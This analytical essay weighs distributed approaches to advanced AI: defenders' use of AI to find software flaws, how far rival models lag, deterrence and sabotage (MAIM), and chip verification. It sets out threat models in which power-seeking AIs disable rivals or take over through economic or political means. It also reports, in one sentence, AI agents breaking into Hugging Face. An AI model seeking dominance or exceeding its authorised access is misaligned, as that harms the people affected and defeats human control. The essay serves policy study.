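So far, the surge in newly discovered flaws has not led to a similar surge in known attacks. By mid-November, only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026, or about one in 500, were on the US government's list of flaws that attackers had used. The list misses attacks that nobody has noticed, and cheaper AI could make it worthwhile to use flaws that criminals now ignore. But it suggests that defenders can do a lot of good by fixing the right few hundred flaws first.

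The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have seen several cases where an AI tool found a flaw and another researcher later found the same one independently. If that is common, attackers and defenders often find the same flaws, and attackers can use any that are still waiting to be fixed. Buterin's prediction therefore depends on fast repair as well as widely available tools.

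### Whether the head start depended on central control

Defenders got to use Mythos Preview first because Anthropic held it back and chose who could have it. This is a form of central control, but it did not make Anthropic a securing actor, because Anthropic could not stop OpenAI or anyone else from developing a similar model.

Supporters of distributed plans can answer that a head start is temporary and leaves nobody permanently in charge. Ji and Lohn argue that restricting access can only help temporarily because other companies soon catch up, and that the lasting solution is to invest in defense. AISI estimated that one recent open-weight model was only four to seven months behind the leading models on hacking tasks. Giving defenders a few months of early access also fits Bostrom's advice to develop protective technology first.

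But nothing in a distributed plan guarantees the head start. It existed in 2026 because the companies with the strongest models chose to limit access to them. If one of those companies had published its model, the others' restraint would have achieved little. National regulators could require a delay, but only in their own countries.

Another answer is that defenders never needed the withheld models. The security writer Bruce Schneier rejects the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). AISI's engineers had several models check the institute's cloud systems, and each model found something worth fixing (*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*). The businesses that fixed 2,100 flaws in three weeks also used a public model.

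This is good evidence that wide access to AI helps defenders, but it also weakens the case for releasing the strongest models immediately. If older models already find more flaws than maintainers can fix, a better bug-finder adds little to defense until more people or tools are available to fix them, but it may help attackers much more. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through Zero Energy, while both Astra models did so every time they finished a run. Holding back the newest model for a few months could therefore hinder attackers more than defenders. The main exception is an organization that wants to test its whole network against the strongest available attacker, and a program for vetted users can provide that access.

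Buterin's worry about concentration still applies, because he considers defense unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead. A company that keeps its best hacking model private might misuse it or lose control of it, as OpenAI lost control of its agents when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. A short delay with steadily wider access fits his view better than an indefinite restriction.

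The results from 2026 support a limited version of his optimism. Well-funded developers who control their own code and can update it quickly seem able to use AI to remove large numbers of flaws. There is much less evidence that volunteers, small organizations and owners of old equipment can keep up. Nobody can measure how much Glasswing helped, because we can't observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April.

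For a distributed plan, the most useful next investment is probably in repair: paying maintainers, testing AI-written fixes and replacing equipment that nobody can update. Anthropic promises in *Expanding Project Glasswing* to shift its support from finding flaws toward fixing them and getting the fixes installed. Ji and Lohn think governments should lead this work, because companies have limited reasons to protect people who aren't their customers. They also note that the US government has cut resources for its own cybersecurity agency, leaving AI companies to fill the gap.

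## How close rivals must stay to the leading AI

Repairing software faster only helps if no AI is so far ahead of the others that it can get past their repairs. The hope that many comparable AIs would prevent this goes back at least to OpenAI's founding as a nonprofit laboratory in December 2015, when Sam Altman and Elon Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that the best protection against misuse of AI was to let as many people as possible have it. Altman argued that society contains criminals because most people are good and together are stronger than the bad ones, and he expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way.

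OpenAI soon moved away from this idea. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, wrote to colleagues that they should share less as they got closer to building powerful AI. He was responding to the worry that an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware could use published research to build an unsafe AI that then rapidly improved itself. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and it has never published the parameters of GPT-4. It did release an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025. That model scored 141 on a capabilities index compiled by the research institute Epoch AI, while GPT-5, a closed model OpenAI released two days later, scored 150.

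Buterin now defends a more cautious version of the 2015 argument. He thinks defense is unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead, so he concludes in *My response to AI 2027* that opposing open-weight models and racing to beat China are both becoming riskier. He also supports Public AI, in which public institutions provide AI as shared infrastructure, so that the people who run essential services can use new capabilities quickly. He wants to help followers keep up while the leaders slow down, and he doesn't want anyone to speed up the most advanced AI just because they plan to publish it.

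Altman's comparison with criminals depends on people being roughly equal in strength, whereas an AI could be 16 times as capable as its rivals.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

Suppose the leading AI's capability doubles every D months, and a follower takes L months to reach the leader's present level. The leader is then 2^(L/D) times as capable as the follower.

| Follower's lag | Doubling every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
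|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

A doubling time of four months is slightly shorter than the 4.7 months AISI estimated for hacking tasks in February 2026, and a doubling time of one month is hypothetical. A follower has to stay within one doubling time of the leader to keep the leader's advantage to a factor of two. A lag that is harmless today could therefore be far too long if progress sped up.

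The model leaves out several things that could matter more than the lag.

- Capability isn't a single quantity that doubles. The best score on Epoch's index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year according to Epoch AI. On that scale a four-month lag is always worth about five points. Nobody knows whether the outcome of a conflict depends more on the ratio or on the difference.
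- Power also depends on chips, factories, money and armies. A follower with ten times as many chips could run more copies of a weaker AI, which might make up for a twofold disadvantage.
- Several followers can work together against the leader, if they trust one another enough.
- Progress can come in jumps. A follower might be two months behind one day and eight months behind the next, without having slowed down at all.

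### How far behind the followers are

Most measurements compare open-weight models with the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer. Epoch AI has done this for general capability and AISI for hacking. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has compared Chinese models with American ones.

| Measured by | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open and best closed models, general capability | 4 months on average |
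| AISI, July 2026 | Best open and best closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (Chinese, open) and leading US models | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

Epoch's estimate of a four-month lag is generous to open models. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch took the best open model and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. If the open model must have the higher score, the average lag rises to six months. The best open and closed models were 8 points apart on average, or nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Epoch also warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers optimize more for the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public tests understate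 the gap by almost a factor of two, although faulty hosting of open models may exaggerate the gap on private tests.

Estimates of how far DeepSeek's V4 Pro trails American models depend on the tests used. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some unpublished ones. On those tests, V4 Pro was closer to GPT-5, released eight months earlier. CAISI's ratings imply that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task V4 Pro solves half the time.

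To test hacking ability, AISI gave models 70 short tasks with five attempts at each. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 did about as well on these tasks as the best closed models released four months before it. On The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. Open models from the first nine months of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months, so open models were catching up.

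But the closed models had just taken a large step forward when GLM-5.2 came out in June. It matched models from November and February, while Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had been available to at least some users since April. AISI doesn't claim that open models will match that jump on the same schedule. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has since overtaken GLM-5.2 as the best open model on hacking tests, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a joint evaluation by AISI and CAISI found it far behind the leading American models. The closed models then improved again. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra turned known software flaws into working attacks on 42% of the tasks in one benchmark, compared with 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

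The leading companies are much closer to one another. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model on Epoch AI's index has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. GPT-4 led for about a year, and Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. These figures count models, so a company's lead can last longer than any of its models' leads if it overtakes itself, as OpenAI did when o1 replaced o1-mini.

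Which model leads also depends on the test. In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the general index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 still led the same company's index for coding agents. This is fairly good news for a balance among companies, but less reassuring for a balance among countries, because every model that has led Epoch's index since 2023 is American. If the US government took control of American laboratories, several close competitors would become one actor, with China about seven months behind.

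### Whether automated research would widen the gap

AI that does AI research could let the leader speed up without the followers. Suppose the leader starts twice as capable, with both sides doubling every four months. If the leader's doubling time then falls to one month and the follower's stays the same, the leader will be 16 times as capable after four months. The follower would need another 16 months at its own pace to reach the level the leader had at four months. But if the follower speeds up equally, the leader stays only twice as capable, and the lag shrinks from four months to one. So rivals can stay balanced as progress speeds up if the means of speeding up spread quickly.

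So far, the public evidence shows that AI helps with some of the work, but doesn't show a clear effect on the gap. Epoch AI found that the share of working days on which contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, completed very-high-effort code rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. That suggests AI is making programmers more productive, but programming is only part of research, and Epoch's index has kept rising at a steady rate. Epoch estimated that open models lagged by three months between 2023 and October 2025 and by four months in 2026, while AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking shrank.

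However, these measurements cover only models that outsiders can test. In October, OpenAI searched the Linux kernel with a model it had not released, so public rankings would not have included it. A company whose AI was speeding up its research would have good reason not to release its best model. The measured lag could then stay at four months while the real lag grew.

Keeping the model private could also slow the followers down. Some companies improve their models through distillation, which means training them on a stronger model's answers. Followers that depend on this method can't catch up with a model they can't query. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is relatively poor at hacking. Buterin supports rules that make laboratories more transparent. Such rules would also help maintain a balance of power, because rivals can't respond to a lead they don't know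 about.

### When one AI ends up dominant

The lead model doesn't say how large a lead is enough to win. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein address this in work on what they call the polarity problem, the question of whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. They assume that the AIs seek power and can improve themselves. The first AI prepares an attack that would permanently disable any rival without a defense. A second AI, which starts later, prepares a defense. In the simplest version, the first AI becomes dominant if

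attack time < lag + defense time.

Suppose the attack takes 30 days to prepare, the defense takes 3 days and the second AI is 15 days behind. The defense is ready on day 18, so both AIs survive. If the attack takes only 6 days and the lag is 60 days, the second AI hasn't started preparing its defense when the attack comes.

The time an AI needs to become capable of attacking or defending doesn't matter if it is the same for both, because it delays both equally. This seems to conflict with the lead model, where a shorter doubling time is dangerous. But a more capable AI could prepare its attack faster, which would make the same lag more likely to be decisive.

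Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that defending is likely to take longer than attacking, and that the lag is likely to be longer than the attack. Either would be enough for one AI to win. They base the first claim on computer security research, which suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, though the balance may shift toward defense when both invest heavily.

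A balance is more likely when the AIs decide for themselves whether to attack. An AI that isn't sure it is ahead has more reason to defend itself, since a rival may already be preparing to strike. More rivals also help, because the leader must defeat all of them to dominate. If the leader had an independent 80% chance of disabling each of five rivals, it would disable all five only about a third of the time. But if all five relied on the same cloud provider, one successful attack might disable them all.

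The authors want several AIs to survive because they think this would be safer for people. If each AI had a 10% chance of being aligned, a single dominant AI would give humanity about a 10% chance of a good outcome, while a large population of AIs would include some on humanity's side. This argument assumes that the aligned tenth could protect people from the rest. The authors also acknowledge that a long war between AIs could kill people who had no part in it.

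### Whether six months is too long

Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about how far a rival could safely lag behind the leading AI when they discussed Buterin's response to AI 2027. Kokotajlo accepted that a rival with an aligned superintelligence could prepare defenses against any particular attack, such as a biological weapon. But he thought AI would be improving so fast by then that a six-month lead would probably be too large. The stronger AI might find an attack the weaker one had missed, or sabotage the weaker one's defenses. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader even while AI was rapidly improving itself.

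Davidson replied that a six-month delay seems fine, because taking over the world would require physical infrastructure, such as factories, robots and power stations, that would take even a brilliant AI years to build.

Davidson and Kokotajlo seem to be imagining different kinds of takeover. Davidson's argument applies to an AI that needs an army of robots to take over. Kokotajlo also considers an AI that uses its lead to drive rival companies out of business with better products, or arranges a merger through political maneuvering. Neither of these routes requires many new factories, and by the time the physical buildup began, there might be nobody independent left to resist it.

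Slow construction also delays defenders. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's terms, a rival six months behind survives only if preparing the defense takes at least six months less than preparing the attack. If the attack takes 36 months to prepare, a rival whose defense takes 24 months finishes six months before the attack is ready, but one whose defense takes 33 months finishes three months too late. Davidson is right that a six-month lag matters less when everything takes years, but slow construction alone doesn't make the rival safe.

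The pace of AI progress matters too. At today's pace, an AI with a six-month lead would be about three times as capable as its rivals, which they might well withstand. If capability doubled every month, the same lead would make it 64 times as capable, and even Kokotajlo's three months would make it eight times as capable. The leading American companies probably meet his standard now, judging by how often the top model changes, but open models and Chinese models generally don't.

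Kokotajlo adds that at least one of the close rivals must have an aligned AI. He expects aligning an AI to set a careful company back by more than three months, so competition could leave only careless companies near the front. Davidson is more hopeful about a world where only one laboratory solves alignment, because its AI could help defend everyone else. He takes this as a reason not to merge all the projects into one. His conclusion holds only if the delay doesn't leave that laboratory too far behind, so the others would have to slow down or adopt its methods.

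### Whether open models protect the balance or arm attackers

An open model limits how far behind anyone can fall. A country with no AI industry can use the best published model as long as it has the chips to run it, and no foreign government or company can take the model away. That matters because the United States briefly put export controls on Anthropic's strongest models in 2026. AISI adds that users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own needs and do safety research that requires access to the parameters. Kokotajlo expects Buterin's strategy to be difficult to carry out, but agrees with him that hostility to open source is becoming riskier.

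The main objection is that attackers get the same model. A company can monitor a closed model for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model, but it permanently loses these options once it publishes the parameters. Users can then also remove the model's trained refusals. AISI hardly needed to, because DeepSeek V4-Pro refused only occasionally and usually complied after a few more attempts, while Kimi K3 helped with attacks without refusing. Cost is hardly an obstacle either, since AISI estimates that a long run on one of its simulated networks costs $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6.

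Open models may also help small attackers more than they help the balance of power. A free download doesn't include computing power. A criminal needs only enough of it to break into one badly protected hospital, but a country trying to keep up with the leader needs enough to run a very large number of copies and train the next model.

Supporters can reply that defenders normally have better models than the open ones. If open models trail by four to seven months, defenders with access to closed models have that long to find and fix flaws before everyone gets the same capability, which is why AISI describes the gap as preparation time. But this creates a conflict within distributed plans, because a longer lag gives defenders more time to prepare while also making it easier for the leader to dominate. With a four-month doubling time, cutting the open-model lag from eight months to four would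 reduce the leader's advantage from four times to two, but would also halve the time for repairs. Open-source maintainers were already falling behind on repairs in 2026.

Treating the two lags separately is one way to ease the conflict. Several companies and governments could stay within weeks of one another without publishing their best models, and release the parameters only after defenders had used the models for a while. In the meantime, Public AI could give hospitals, utilities and smaller countries access through services monitored for misuse. Several independent institutions would have to run these services, because a single operator could cut off everyone else.

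Nobody can currently enforce such a delay worldwide. A company that trails the leaders has a commercial reason to publish its model early, since many customers would choose a free model they can keep over a somewhat better one they have to rent. The length of the delay would also have to depend on what the model can do, because six months might be far too short for one that could help design a virus but would protect nobody if the model were only a better translator.

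## What deters defectors when nobody can enforce the rules

When no single actor is in charge, nobody can force every company to hold back a dangerous model, or every government to keep a promise not to build one. Companies and governments will restrain themselves only if they expect breaking the rules to leave them worse off.

### The attacker's choice

An attacker gains G if an attack works and loses L if somebody catches or stops it, which happens with probability p. If doing nothing costs nothing, attacking pays when

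(1 − p)G > pL.

Defenders deter an attack if their chance of stopping it is above G/(G + L), where G is what the attacker gains if the attack succeeds and L is what it loses if the attack is stopped. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 40, the threshold is 10/50, or 20%, so defenders who would stop only one attack in four could still deter it.

| Gain | Loss | Detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
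| 10 | 90 | over 10% |
| 10 | 40 | over 20% |
| 100 | 40 | over 71% |
| 1,000 | 40 | over 96% |

A hacker needs only one way into a system, but one who fears exposure has to avoid mistakes at every stage, because any of them can give the whole operation away. In 2009 the security blogger Richard Bejtlich called this the intruder's dilemma, and added that bigger intrusions are easier to notice. Larger conspiracies are also easier to expose. If a secret AI project employs 100 people and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that somebody does is 63%.

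Cryptographers have made the idea of deterrence precise in protocols that let people who distrust one another compute something together without revealing their private data. Earlier designs mostly assumed either that participants follow the rules or that they will do anything to cheat, and protocols that protected against determined cheaters were very slow. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell proposed a middle case, the covert adversary, who cheats only if the risk of exposure is low enough. Their protocols guarantee that honest participants detect any cheating with a probability of at least ε, the deterrence factor.

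In the basic protocol, one side prepares two encrypted copies of the computation, and the other side opens one at random to check it. If one copy is rigged, the other side catches it half the time, so ε is 1/2. Preparing ten copies raises ε to 9/10. An ε of 1/2 more than satisfies the deterrence inequality when the gain is 10 and the loss is 40. If the gain is 1,000 with the same loss, even 9/10 is too low, and by the same pattern deterrence would require 27 copies.

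Aumann and Lindell define ε as the chance of detection when cheating actually occurs. Measuring detection across all rounds would understate how good the checks are, because someone who cheats in 1% of rounds can be caught in at most 1% of them. The same distinction matters in arms control, where a country with a clean inspection record may be honest, or may cheat rarely under inspectors who would miss most violations.

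Detection also has to lead to a loss. With no world police, that loss comes from separate governments and companies cutting off trade, chips or cooperation, and they have to believe the accusation first. *Calling Out Cheaters* extends covert security so that whoever detects cheating also gets a certificate that can convince outsiders. Few real attacks leave evidence that good. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2023) models a defender who gets only a noisy signal about whether an attack occurred and which of several rivals was responsible. One aggressive rival can then make the others more willing to attack. Suppose two countries are equally likely to be behind an attack. If one becomes three times as active, the defender's suspicion of the other falls from 50% to 25%, so the other can attack with less fear of retaliation.

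The inequality leaves out what a government expects to lose by not attacking. If an attack gains 10 when undetected and loses 40 when detected, a 50% chance of detection gives it an expected value of −15. A government that expects to lose more than 15 by waiting would still attack. Deterrence therefore depends partly on how safe potential attackers feel.

### When protection looks like a threat

A state that arms to protect itself makes its neighbors less secure, so they arm too, and everyone can end up worse off even if nobody wanted to attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978) that the severity of this dilemma depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage and whether others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

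| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Others can't tell the two apart | Very dangerous, since even peaceful states have to prepare to attack | The dilemma exists, but states can often be secure at the same time |
| Others can tell the two apart | Aggression may pay, but others get a warning | Very stable |

Air filters belong in the bottom right corner because they don't frighten anyone. An AI that finds software flaws belongs closer to the top left, because the same model can help repair a power grid or shut one down.

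In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI often work the same way, so inspectors could tell them apart only by looking into a country's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognizable, through watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid losing access to markets.

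The cartel would change Jervis's second variable without a world authority. It would reassure governments about rivals that deploy military AI openly. But a state planning a surprise attack would have a strong reason to develop its weapon on ordinary civilian hardware, and the lack of a military label would then falsely reassure its rivals.

### Promises backed by future punishment

Even rivals who could gain by cheating once may cooperate if they expect to deal with each other for a long time. In each round of the standard model, each side gets R if both cooperate and P if both cheat, and a side that cheats while the other cooperates gets T. Each side cooperates until the other cheats, then cheats in every later round. The number δ, between 0 and 1, is how much the next round counts compared with this one. It is lower for sides that are impatient or doubt that there will be a next round.

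Cooperating forever is worth R/(1 − δ), while cheating now is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is therefore the better choice if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, δ must be at least 2/4, or 0.5. If the temptation T rises to 21, δ must be at least 18/20, or 0.9. A larger temptation requires more patience, but sufficiently patient rivals can still cooperate. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024) extends a related model by the political scientist James Fearon to states that care more about the present than the future, and covers outcomes where they fight and outcomes where they keep the peace.

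This reasoning fails when a single defection can leave everyone else unable to punish it. A country that uses a secret superintelligence to disarm everyone else gets T in that round and in every later one. Its total payoff is T/(1 − δ), which is larger than the R/(1 − δ) it would get by cooperating, however patient it is.

Even a chance that such a move will succeed can be enough to make cheating worthwhile. Suppose cheating brings permanent dominance with probability q and the usual punishment otherwise. In the first example, a player with δ = 0.9 cheats if q is above 44%, and an almost perfectly patient player cheats if it is above 50%. In the second example, where T is 21, the almost perfectly patient player cheats if q is above 10%. More patience can't raise these thresholds much further, because the prize now lasts as long as the punishment would.

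A distributed plan can use ordinary reciprocity for minor violations, such as a late safety report or a model published a month early. But if a violation might be decisive, other countries have to act before it succeeds, which creates its own danger.

### Why a fast shift in power invites attack

In 1995, Fearon explained how two rational states can go to war even though both would prefer a peaceful bargain. One cause is a commitment problem. A state that is about to become much stronger can't credibly promise not to use its new strength, so its rival may prefer to fight immediately.

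Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100 over the long run, of which 10 is available this year. If they fought a war, the winner would get everything and each side would lose 10. B has a 50% chance of winning today, so fighting is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to B. But A's AI project will reduce B's chance to 10% by next year. A war over the remaining 90 would then be worth 9 − 10 = −1 to B, so A could offer B almost nothing and B would have to accept. Even if A hands over the whole 10 this year, B gets about 10 by waiting and 40 by fighting. A would rather promise B half of the future than fight now, but nobody could make A keep that promise.

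If the shift were slower and B's chance of winning fell only to 48% by next year, waiting would be worth about 43 to B, and a bargain would be possible. A distributed plan that keeps rivals close in power therefore also removes a reason for war, as long as they can see that they are close.

Fearon doubts that AI will produce the extreme version of this shift. In his chapter of the RAND and Perry World House collection, he argues that artificial general intelligence would not give a country a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons, or a perfect defense against them. Nobody could realistically test such an operation, and the rival could use decoys, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons. Even a state with an enormous lead in wealth and conventional military power could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one.

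If he is right, countries with nuclear weapons have less reason to panic than the example suggests. That wouldn't help countries without them, and frightened leaders may still believe otherwise. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that fear of a disarming strike could motivate a preventive attack even if such a strike is technically infeasible. Sarah Kreps therefore thinks a long period of uncertainty about rivals' progress may be more dangerous than a fast and transparent race. Miles Brundage, however, argues that racing encourages everyone to neglect safety. For a distributed plan, transparency without a race would address both concerns, but that combination is also the hardest to achieve.

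### Sabotage in place of a world police

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former Google chief executive) and Alexandr Wang (technology entrepreneur) argue that any superpower would try to disable a rival's AI project if the rival might use its lead to gain total dominance or might lose control of a superintelligence. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Since each power knows that the others would sabotage a bid for dominance, each has a reason not to start one.

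The proposal works through a series of steps that give the rival repeated chances to back down.

1. States spy on one another's AI projects and make clear which kinds would alarm them. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation of AI without people.
2. If a project crosses that line, rivals sabotage it covertly, for example by corrupting a training run.
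3. They move on to open cyberattacks if covert sabotage doesn't work.
4. They bomb the data centers or the power stations that supply them.
5. As a last resort, they threaten or attack things that have nothing to do with AI.

To maintain the standoff, governments would also have to develop methods of sabotage, build data centers far from cities so that a strike would kill few civilians, and avoid fortifying them so heavily that rivals thought they were preparing to seek dominance. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage is already realistic because data centers for the most advanced AI are too large and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, most laboratories have poor security, and powerful states could block the supply of AI chips for months or years.

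MAIM fits a distributed plan because no single power could overrule all the others. But only a few countries could carry out the sabotage it relies on. If the United States and China agreed on what to sabotage, they might together have most of a securing actor's power over everyone else.

### What the threat needs

The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, and much of the criticism concerns how the two differ. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list what makes nuclear deterrence effective. A launch is unmistakable, everyone can see where it came from, and the forces needed to retaliate are almost certain to survive and succeed. AI progress, by contrast, is gradual and partly hidden, and an attack on a data center might fail.

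Hendrycks and Khoja reply that under MAIM, a state sabotages a project before it succeeds rather than retaliating afterward. The state therefore needs no weapons that can survive a first strike, and the threat can deter even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. This answers part of the objection, but the victim of covert sabotage may still want revenge, and may punish the wrong country if it can't identify the saboteur.

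To deter a defector, the threat of sabotage has to meet several conditions. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) uses general deterrence theory to ask whether rivals could monitor the red line, whether sabotage would work, whether anyone would dare to carry it out, and whether the damage would outweigh the gain from crossing the line.

**Violations can be hard to see.** AI takes over research gradually, so a country could approach full automation in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Arnold (2025) adds in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that chips and data centers are poor guides to progress when better algorithms can replace some of them. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. The purpose of spying is also ambiguous, because an agent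 who checks a rival's progress can steal its methods too.

Missing a real bid for dominance could be disastrous, and so could acting on a false alarm. In a hypothetical example, 5 of every 100 large AI projects are bids for dominance, and intelligence agencies recognize 90% of those but also flag 10% of the harmless ones. They would flag 4.5 real bids and 9.5 harmless projects, so about two-thirds of their alarms would be false. Waiting for better evidence reduces false alarms, but Arnold fears that a government expecting a sudden breakthrough would not dare to wait.

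Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections an intelligence recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They also deny that a red line has to be precise. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would lead to war, yet nobody has taken the grid down. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a government that blacks out a country knows that it is attacking, while a laboratory that automates a little more of its research each month may sincerely think it is doing normal business.

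Sabotage may slow an AI project without stopping it. A developer whose training run has been corrupted can go back to an earlier copy. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the strategy games the essay describes, the United States and China routinely sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects slowed but continued, though these games are a small and informal sample.

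Security also has to fall within a narrow range. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that it has to be good enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing the AI, yet poor enough for rival states to watch the project and sabotage it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable. This creates a conflict for distributed plans, because the software repairs that protect a hospital would also protect a secret superintelligence project.

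A state that sabotages a rival's AI project also risks retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a severe enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, especially while they remain unsure what superintelligence can do. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, considers the MAIM argument an example of the hype about military AI. Governments that share this view would be unlikely to bomb a data center.

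Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials understand the stakes, and they note that spying on rivals and preparing cyberattacks is already those officials' job. This makes the covert steps fairly believable, but it gives less reason to believe in the later ones, which a president would have to order.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a country loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well try. In the deterrence inequality, L, the extra loss from a failed attempt, is then small. If dominance is worth 100 and a failed attempt leaves a country only 5 worse off than giving up, sabotage has to succeed over 95% of the time to deter anyone. Threatening wider attacks would increase L, but it would also make war more likely.

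The best reply is that a country can give up a bid for dominance and still have AI. If rivals threaten only the most dangerous methods, a country keeps the rest of its AI industry unless it uses them. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even a determined country would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow the project and reveal the country's intentions. This makes restraint more attractive, but only if rivals can attack the dangerous project and spare the rest, which takes very good intelligence.

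The incentive for sabotage remains despite these objections. As Hendrycks and Khoja argue, poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Their proposal is much more convincing as a way to slow a race and get governments to negotiate than as a permanent safeguard. They themselves describe it as something to rely on for some years, until states can move to a more stable arrangement with better verification.

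### Raising the chance of detection

Rivals could deter cheating by making it easier to detect. The measures in *Superintelligence Strategy* include checking where AI chips are and using AI to help inspect data centers. Neither requires a world police force, because the countries involved can inspect one another.

A location check could use the speed of light. The chip holds a secret key and signs a reply to a message from a server in a known place. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometers from the server. Delaying the reply can make the chip seem farther away but never closer. A smuggler would have to extract the key to fake a closer location, so the chip also needs protection against tampering.

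Inspectors who have a list of a country's chips can check a random sample instead of every chip. If the country secretly uses 1% of its 100,000 declared chips for a forbidden project, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Inspectors could also sample training runs. A developer could hand over sealed records of all its runs before it knew which ones the inspectors would open, much as a participant in Aumann and Lindell's protocol prepares every copy before the other side chooses.

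Several imperfect checks can combine into a strong one. If inspections would expose a violation 50% of the time, whistleblowers 30% of the time and foreign intelligence 30% of the time, and the three are independent, the chance that at least one exposes it is about 75%. That is enough to deter someone who stands to gain 10 and lose 40, but not someone who stands to gain 1,000.

Random checks on declared chips don't detect undeclared ones, so inspectors would also have to track chips from the factory and look for unexplained power use. Commercial secrecy also makes inspection harder. An AI inspector could help by reading a company's records and reporting only whether it had broken a rule, but both sides would have to trust the AI. Arnold objects that such tools don't exist yet and may arrive only after AI has passed the critical thresholds.

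MIRI would draw the red line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or at their concentration in data centers. Factories and large buildings are much easier to watch than the progress of an algorithm, and an earlier line would leave more time to respond. But countries would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI. A limit on chips also becomes less useful as algorithms improve.

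Hendrycks and his co-authors hope the threat of sabotage will persuade countries to accept inspections, but MIRI replies that the threat isn't credible unless states can already see what to attack. Existing espionage could make the first threats credible if it is good enough to reveal the largest projects. Reassurance may be just as important as threats. Mueller lists shared technology and transparency alongside defenses and threats of punishment as ways to prevent attacks on AI projects. In the terms above, defenses raise p, punishment raises L, and sharing reduces the harm of doing nothing.

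Hardware could penalize violations as well as detect them. Buterin's hardware pause would halt large AI projects everywhere, but a variant could target only a country caught cheating, by refusing the weekly approval its chips need to keep running. That country would lose computing power without a missile strike. To prevent any one body from shutting down everyone's AI, five countries could each hold part of the signing key, with three parts needed to renew a country's approval. No country could cut off another on its own, or keep its own approval if the other four refused. But if the system covered every chip on Earth, any three of the five could overrule everyone else, and the plan would come close to having a securing actor.

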